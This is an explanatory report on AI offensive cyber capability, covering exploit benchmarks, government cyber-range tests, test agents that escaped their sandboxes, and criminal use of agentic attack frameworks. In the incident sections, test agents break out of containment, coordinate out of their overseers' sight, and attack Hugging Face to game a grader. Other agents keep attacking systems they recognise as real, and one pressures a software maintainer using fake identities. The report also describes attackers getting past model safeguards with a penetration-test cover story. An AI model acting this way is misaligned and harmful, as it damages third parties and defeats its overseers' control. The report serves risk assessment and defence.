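The top row used to be normal. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. The two-week row is about how long a public exploit took to appear in 2023 for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw in widely used networking equipment. In this example, attackers gain little when the time to exploit falls from 30 days to 14, but a great deal when it falls from 14 days to one. Releasing fixes faster, as Mozilla has started to do, takes back some of that gain.

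One hour is probably too short an estimate for Firefox, though. The researchers told the model which changes were security fixes and how severe the flaws were. An attacker watching Mozilla's code would first have to pick those changes out from the routine ones. A model could also do this sorting, but the study didn't measure it.

The study acknowledges that it leaves out several other parts of a real attack. An attacker still has to find computers with the flaw, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits are useful only to somebody who can already run programs on the machine. But the study does show that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit, which used to take a scarce expert weeks, can now take hours.

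### Tests with the defences switched on

Two benchmarks from May 2026 address the complaint about missing protections, and they also let researchers compare models from different companies.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge, with its standard defences on. For each flaw, the model gets the fix and a short description. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers require the model to run the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control inside the engine's sandbox, reach memory outside the sandbox, and run code of its choice. Software does all the grading. For the two lowest tiers, it records which code ran and compares how the faulty and repaired engines behave. For the higher tiers, it uses random values that change from run to run, so a model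 can't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

All nine models could reach the faulty code in nearly every case. The eight publicly available models each triggered between 5 and 27 of the 41 flaws, but none got its own code to run in the standard set-up. Mythos Preview did so for 18 flaws. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did so for one flaw, but only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. In a browser, running code this way would give an attacker control of one tab, according to Cheng and colleagues, so the attacker would still need further steps to get beyond it.

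Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 on average, so three attempts at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000. Including failed attempts, that is roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, well below the $10,000 Google offers to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw like these.

There is some evidence on the quality of the exploits, though quality is harder to measure than cost. For one of the flaws, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the known public exploits worked only some of the time. The exploit used an approach that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

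*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the second benchmark and is much larger. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs (520), the Linux kernel (193) and V8 (185). The model starts with a proof of concept and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a protected secret. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. With the main defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and the slightly older GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15.

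Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and reran the successful cases. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other models' totals fell to zero. Ordinary defences therefore stopped more than 70% of even the best model's exploits, which is good news for anyone running up-to-date software. A test without defences is also a fairly poor guide to how often the same model would succeed against a normal computer.

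With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym, or 9%, compared with 44% in ExploitBench. The choice of flaws probably explains much of the gap. ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, while ExploitGym includes many that perhaps nobody could exploit. ExploitBench also shows the model the fix and allows three attempts, while ExploitGym withholds the fix and allows one. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws are exploitable, even with defences off. By that estimate, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the exploitable flaws, rather than 17% of all 898.

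ExploitGym may understate the danger in other ways too. In 69 further cases, Mythos Preview got the secret by exploiting a different flaw from the intended one. The benchmark counts these as failures, but which flaw worked wouldn't matter to an attacker. With six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when time ran out, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after half an hour.

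However, the companies had switched off their safeguards for the tests. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt GPT-5.5 made under the usual instructions.

Models can also exploit flaws other than memory errors. Cheng and colleagues tested them on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation, the models had to find and exploit a flaw in each of 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model. The success rate is more informative than the dollar total, because a single contract that holds a lot of money can greatly increase the total.

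### Seven months ahead of trend

To see how unusual Mythos Preview was, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), scoring in April 2026 roughly what the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

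Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good. Epoch AI attributes this disagreement partly to early comparisons that used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and partly to older benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The index summarizes the benchmarks, so it is not separate evidence. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the smart contracts and a set of simulated networks, so any weakness in those tests affects the index too. The seven-month estimate also has a wide interval, so it is imprecise. Still, even a three-month lead over a rising trend would be a real jump, and newer models have since overtaken Mythos Preview.

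### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that the company released in September 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | New V8 flaws, June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

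The Claude Fable figures come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI ran its own two models without safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is also substantially better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench.

Epoch AI explains that ExploitBench's headline score is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates, so a score below 100% doesn't show how many flaws the model fully exploited. FireCompass, a security company, quotes Anthropic's figures of 78% for Mythos 5 and 34% for GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 had fully exploited none of the flaws in Lee and Brumley's standard set-up. A score of 100% does mean full success on every flaw. In May the best model fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws, and by September the benchmark could no longer measure further improvement.

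ExploitGym scores also depend on the set-up. GPT-5.5's 120 successes within two hours amount to 13%, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives about 26% for the same model in June. It also gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version for verified defenders. Astra's 42.4% is therefore much higher than the scores of other general-purpose models, but only slightly higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber's score in June.

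Another problem with the perfect ExploitBench score is that the flaws were public, so Astra may have seen information about them in training. OpenAI therefore built the test in the last column, which uses 20 serious V8 flaws from the preceding three months. Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts. Memorised answers on ExploitBench may explain some of the drop from 100%, but the new test also includes official releases of Chrome and flaws that may not be exploitable at all. Sol scored 5.5%, partly because of a limit on the number of steps, and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

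During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which experts had the model attack a browser and an operating system with strong defences. It found unknown flaws in both. For the browser, it built a complete attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The Firefox tests had left out this step.

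Astra still fails at many harder tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave it real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no known route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges and exploited several zero-days. But Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

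## Can AI break into a whole network without human help?

The best AI models can take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. During tests in 2026, AI agents also broke into several real organisations that no person had told them to attack. There is much less evidence on whether they could get past a security team that was looking for them.

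### What a cyber range measures

A single exploit gives an attacker one machine at most. Cyber ranges test whether an agent can go further, by planning a route through the whole network and carrying on when a plan fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, has built several. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level hacking puzzles "only test specific skills in isolation", while real attacks involve dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks.

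Small error rates compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the attack only about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the attack 72% of the time.

Recovering from mistakes helps even more. If the agent with the 90% success rate can notice a failure and try each step up to three times, it gets through each step 99.9% of the time and completes the whole attack 97% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem may fail the same way three times, and each failed attempt on a real network may set off an alarm.

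### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The network has weak defences and a route that its designers deliberately left open.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, so it was much better at individual tasks than at putting a whole attack together. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expected a higher limit to improve the results.

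Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer that runs physical machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking control systems.

A newer version of Mythos Preview did better a month later. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. The news site The Decoder reported that no model had passed Cooling Tower before. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones, but even one success shows that a model can complete the attack.

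These ranges were easier to attack than most real networks. They had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the agents were not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had given it access to the network.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. However, AISI calls its set of tasks narrow and wasn't sure whether a new, faster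 trend had begun.

### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain a useful test for some time, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network divided into corporate, management and research sections, with automated protection on its computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the simulation, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

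Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the range's purpose as testing whether models could find and exploit an unintended route. The agents started with a connection to the network but no passwords. AISI told them to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in the research section and gave them no other guidance.

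GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

| Range | Results reported | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
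| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was very reliable on this network. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which an agent with a 75% success rate would do only about 3% of the time. The runs are weaker evidence of how often the model would get into a different network, because they all attacked the same one.

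The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest solve took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. For comparison, each of Mythos Preview's Windows exploits in June cost about $2,000.

Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with AISI's five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model spent its five hours passing a test, while AISI spent its five months building one, so the figures don't show whether an AI attacker is faster than a human one.

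AISI was particularly struck that the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems they encountered, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. This matters because defenders can prepare more easily for known attack tools than for new ones that an agent makes during the intrusion.

### How much like a real network was it?

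AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model with tighter restrictions than the version AISI tested. OpenAI's safeguards also seem to be improving. In tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards limit who can use the capability today, but the capability still exists, and they will matter less when open-weight models reach the same level.

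A more serious problem is that no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder, although Zero Energy had automated protection. The test therefore couldn't measure whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do lasting damage while somebody tried to stop it.

Irregular's September tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that defenders could make a large difference if they are watching for attacks. On short tasks, the model succeeded 100% of the time both at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well at evasion (51%), even though it never solved Zero Energy and Astra solved it every time.

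Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. AISI says a network without cloud services is unusual today. An attacker has less to explore in a small, tidy network, but the network also has fewer mistakes to exploit. Old equipment would probably have made the attack easier, while cloud services might have made it harder or easier, depending on how well the company had set them up.

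Two other gaps clearly favoured the models. The computers had no security fixes from September 2026 onwards, though AISI ran its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. A well-run company would have had both defences, though many real companies are two months behind with some of their fixes.

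A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that these models can go from a foothold to control, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. A foothold isn't rare, since criminals can buy a stolen password or trick an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

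Other limits make the result an underestimate, and AISI treats it as a lower bound. The models had no internet access during the test, and AISI thinks better software around them, a larger budget or a person steering them could all improve their results.

### What AISI and the NCSC concluded

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help" and that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, but it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that progress is slowing. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

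The NCSC calls the advance "a major step change" and, in line with the decision test, urges organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

AISI also says its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI's evidence concerns the second of these abilities.

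In Irregular's assessment, however, GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", and the model failed the hardest challenges, which used real software and hardware. Zero Energy was not fully hardened. It followed many good security practices but lacked some important ones, and nobody was watching it. Both results make sense if GPT-6 Astra can now beat networks that are better protected than many companies' but not the best-protected systems.

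### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Cyber ranges are artificial, but in 2026 several AI agents left their test environments and attacked real organisations. The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

OpenAI had instructed each agent to exploit a specified flaw in a test program, though this was impossible in some cases. The agents did not have open internet access, but they got out of their restricted environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability. They then reached the live systems that run Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

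METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from the research group Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

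Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to get a passing score on tasks that many of them could not complete honestly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on every task. But they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained their answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the cheat would have worked without the attack.

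The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. One agent acted as an organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this organiser. Together, the agents achieved things that METR judged none could have achieved alone, partly because some were willing to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

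METR's figures are approximate. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't see some of the communication. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes it.

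Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the attack by slowing its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins at three organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had missed.

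All four happened in exercises Irregular built for Anthropic. The prompts gave the model a fictional scenario and told it to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They also said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. None of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it reached | What it did as evidence mounted that the target was real |
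|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's system, stored passwords and personal data | Mostly treated the systems as permitted targets |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
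| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Some details in the first row come from OffSeq's summary of Anthropic's disclosure. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs against the same company, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Each of the other incidents was a single run. In every case, one copy of the model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

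Anthropic says that in the three incidents it described in July, Claude broke in using only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. These weaknesses are vulnerabilities under the broad definition, but finding them didn't take the skill that ExploitBench or Zero Energy demands. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

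Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, since the models had false information about where they were. In September it withdrew much of that defence, judging that the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

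The internal research model may have stopped by luck. Anthropic also reran that incident, and the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Newer models may therefore be less likely to cause such accidents, but the improvement is too small to rely on.

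### Incidents at AISI, Meta and Google

AISI had its own incident in late July, while comparing two cyber ranges. It had told the agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction.

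AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it.

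The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The most serious attempts all failed, though AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. It has found no resulting harm. This is only one incident, but it shows how an alert person can stop an agent that would have got past an automatic check.

Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agents to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. Impossible or broken tasks therefore contributed to the rule-breaking here, as they did at OpenAI. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

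Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

### From accidents to deliberate attacks

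The breaches clearly pass the real-systems test, which answers the objection that researchers build the networks in cyber ranges themselves. Nobody had prepared Hugging Face or Anthropic's victims for an experiment. Agents chose these targets, found real weaknesses in them and used what they found to go further, with no person approving the steps.

They also affect how reassuring it is that Zero Energy had no security team. A good team might well catch an agent like GPT-6 Astra, but at least two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. An undefended range may be more realistic for organisations like these than it seems.

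The *International AI Safety Report* correctly noted in February 2026 that nobody had reported an end-to-end AI attack. But Opus 4.6 had arguably already carried one out in the January incident, which Anthropic didn't find until August. Similar statements about attackers may also miss attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

The breaches don't show how often such attacks would succeed. Anthropic found seven harmful runs among a very large number of records, but most of the other runs presumably never had a chance to attack a real system. The victims in those runs were also easy targets. An agent that scans 9,000 systems and gets into one can find a weak company, but it may not be able to break into a specific company chosen in advance. The Hugging Face attack was more focused, but it involved about 700 agents and an AI company's computing budget.

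These cases are even weaker evidence about criminal use. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, the agents ran without the safeguards that protect public models, and some of the models were not public. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The agents were also trying to finish an exercise or get a better score. A criminal would need them to steal something valuable or lock a company's files, and then keep control long enough to get paid.

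McKerchar, a security executive writing for Sophos, argued that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about attackers, and that long-established security basics still determine the outcome. He is right that better isolation would have prevented these accidents, but it would not stop someone who deliberately connects an agent to the internet and gives it a target.

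## Are attackers using it?

Criminals and state-backed groups have used AI agents to break into real organisations since at least the summer of 2025. By autumn 2026 they were doing it often enough that British and American agencies issued public warnings. This meets the attacker-use test, although in many cases it is unclear who the attackers were, how they first got in, or how much of the work a person did.

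### How investigators can tell

An intruder's request to a victim's server looks much the same whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI model wrote it, so investigators have to look for other signs of AI use. Some of these signs are much more reliable than others.

Labels are the easiest sign of AI use to find. Many of the attacks in autumn 2026 used an attack framework called ARTEX, which tends to label its own activity. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, the FBI tells defenders to look for the word "artex" in file names and in the text that programs use to identify themselves to a server. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a study from the cloud security company Wiz, also found labels such as "pentest" and "recon", followed by increasing task numbers.

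Anyone can remove or forge a label in minutes, and the FBI warns that attackers may switch to reassuring words such as "authorized". A label also doesn't identify the attacker. ARTEX has hundreds of modified copies, and McCarthy and Ramati stress that unrelated groups use them.

An attacker's pace is harder to fake, but people often read too much into it. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that attacked one of Amazon's decoy servers. The agent took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. Few people could keep up that pace, but an ordinary script could easily exceed it, and attackers have used scripts for decades.

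How an intruder adapts is better evidence. The FBI lists quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. A script can do these things only if its author foresaw the situation. Amazon's decoy offered made-up tools, and 348 milliseconds after reading their descriptions, the agent picked the one that returned passwords. A script that searched for the right keyword might have done the same, but it would have been less likely to cope with everything that followed.

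Investigators can also look for the attackers' own machines. An ARTEX operator controls the framework through a web console, which was open to the internet by default and often still had its original password. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 1,400 of these consoles and later more than 1,600. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* puts the number of internet addresses that might host ARTEX at about 4,100.

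These counts measure installations, not attacks. Some of the consoles presumably belong to people testing their own networks, which is what the developer said ARTEX was for. Scans also miss consoles behind firewalls. Still, the counts show that the tool is popular.

The evidence is much better when investigators can read the files on a machine the attacker used. Coding assistants log the user's prompts, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of logs that attackers left behind. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) draws on similar records from an attacker's servers. These logs record what the attacker asked for and what the model did, so they are direct evidence of how much of the attack was AI-driven. Investigators still have to compare them with the victim's records, because a model can report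 a success that never happened.

A model's provider has the fullest logs, covering every request a customer makes against every victim. But outsiders usually can't verify what the provider says the logs contain. The provider also has no record of attacks that use an open-weight model on a private machine.

All of these methods work best on careless attackers, who leave consoles open and labels in place. The public record therefore probably misses some cases and may make attackers look less skilled than they typically are.

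### The Claude campaigns of 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the owners. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude for advice and also had it carry out parts of the intrusions, including finding targets and collecting passwords.

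Anthropic described the better-known case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic was highly confident was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified victims.

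The attackers built a system that split an intrusion into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. They told Claude it was working for a security company on a legitimate test. Claude surveyed the targets, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and stepped in at about four to six points per campaign, for example to approve the move from surveying a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

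Many security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic had published none of the technical details that normally accompany such reports, like the attackers' internet addresses or file fingerprints, so other companies couldn't check their own records for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, made this complaint and said existing defences would probably detect the tools involved, most of which were ordinary open-source programs. Others doubted that attackers could get so much useful work out of a model that often frustrated honest users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in portraying its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective.

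The complaint about missing details is fair, and nobody outside the company has been able to verify the campaign fully. However, Anthropic had the best kind of evidence, because the model ran on its own computers. It also disclosed unflattering facts about its product, including that the attackers got past its safeguards with a simple cover story and that Claude sometimes invented results.

The figure of 80% to 90% doesn't show how much of the expert work the agent did. If an agent runs 1,000 commands while a person makes six decisions, the agent has done more than 99% of the actions, but the six decisions may include the ones that needed an expert. The published account does support the more modest claim that Claude found flaws and wrote exploits for them while people supervised, which is AI-driven exploitation by the definition used here. Because people approved the important steps, the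 account is also consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*'s statement three months later that nobody had reported a fully end-to-end AI attack.

### From espionage to ordinary crime

In early 2026 a much less capable attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls. CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls* quotes CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, whose team investigated. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. Moses concluded that the AI had given the attacker efficiency and scale but not deeper skill.

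In March and April 2026, the security company Check Point also found several criminal operations that had relied on Claude Code for weeks at a time. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) concludes that AI-run attacks have moved from experimental use by states to ordinary crime.

In May 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported the first case of attackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, which CSIS had called hypothetical. Criminals had an exploit for a flaw in a popular open-source server administration tool, and Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit would have let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google believed that the criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, and that its warning to the tool's maker may have prevented this.

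Google's evidence was the exploit code. It had the neat layout and long explanatory comments typical of code written by a language model, and it included a severity score that didn't exist anywhere else. This is weaker evidence than a prompt log, because a tidy programmer could have written the comments, although it is hard to see why a person would invent a severity score. Even if Google was right, we can't tell from the code whether the model found the flaw by itself or with a person's guidance.

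Two months later, attackers used agents against Taiwan's government. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that the agents had mapped 21 connected government systems, taken over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Tenable describes the attack as "near-autonomous".

These cases were still fairly unusual. In September, Google described only the more advanced attackers as starting to move from asking chatbots for help to running agents, according to its post *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). By the time it published that post on 30 October, Google was giving companies instructions for dealing with agents already inside their networks.

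### ARTEX

ARTEX accounts for much of this change. It is designed to run penetration tests autonomously. These are attacks that a company commissions on itself to find its weaknesses. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, released it free on the code-sharing site GitHub. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, dates the release to July 2026 and the first malicious use to August, though some news reports put the release in August.

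An operator types a goal into ARTEX in ordinary language. The framework divides the goal into tasks, assigns them to several agents and turns the agents' decisions into commands. It covers every stage of an intrusion, from surveying the target to extracting its data, and one person can run it against many organisations at once. It doesn't include an AI model, so the operator has to connect one.

The developer said he had intended the tool for authorised tests, denied responsibility for any crimes and took the code down in October. By then other people had copied it and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO was available, so removing the original has done little to stop its use.

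The FBI says some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control, in under three hours. These are presumably the fastest cases, and the alert doesn't give a typical time. For comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra needed at least five hours to take over AISI's Zero Energy range. ARTEX users mostly had much weaker models, so their speed probably reflects how poorly some victims had protected their systems.

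Most of the attackers used cheap Chinese models, according to the FBI. It bases this on an analysis of ARTEX installations under attackers' control, where DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common. The FBI says attackers used these models because they were good enough, cost little, and showed no sign of refusing when the operator described the job as a penetration test. The attackers in the espionage case Anthropic reported needed the same cover story to get past Claude's safeguards.

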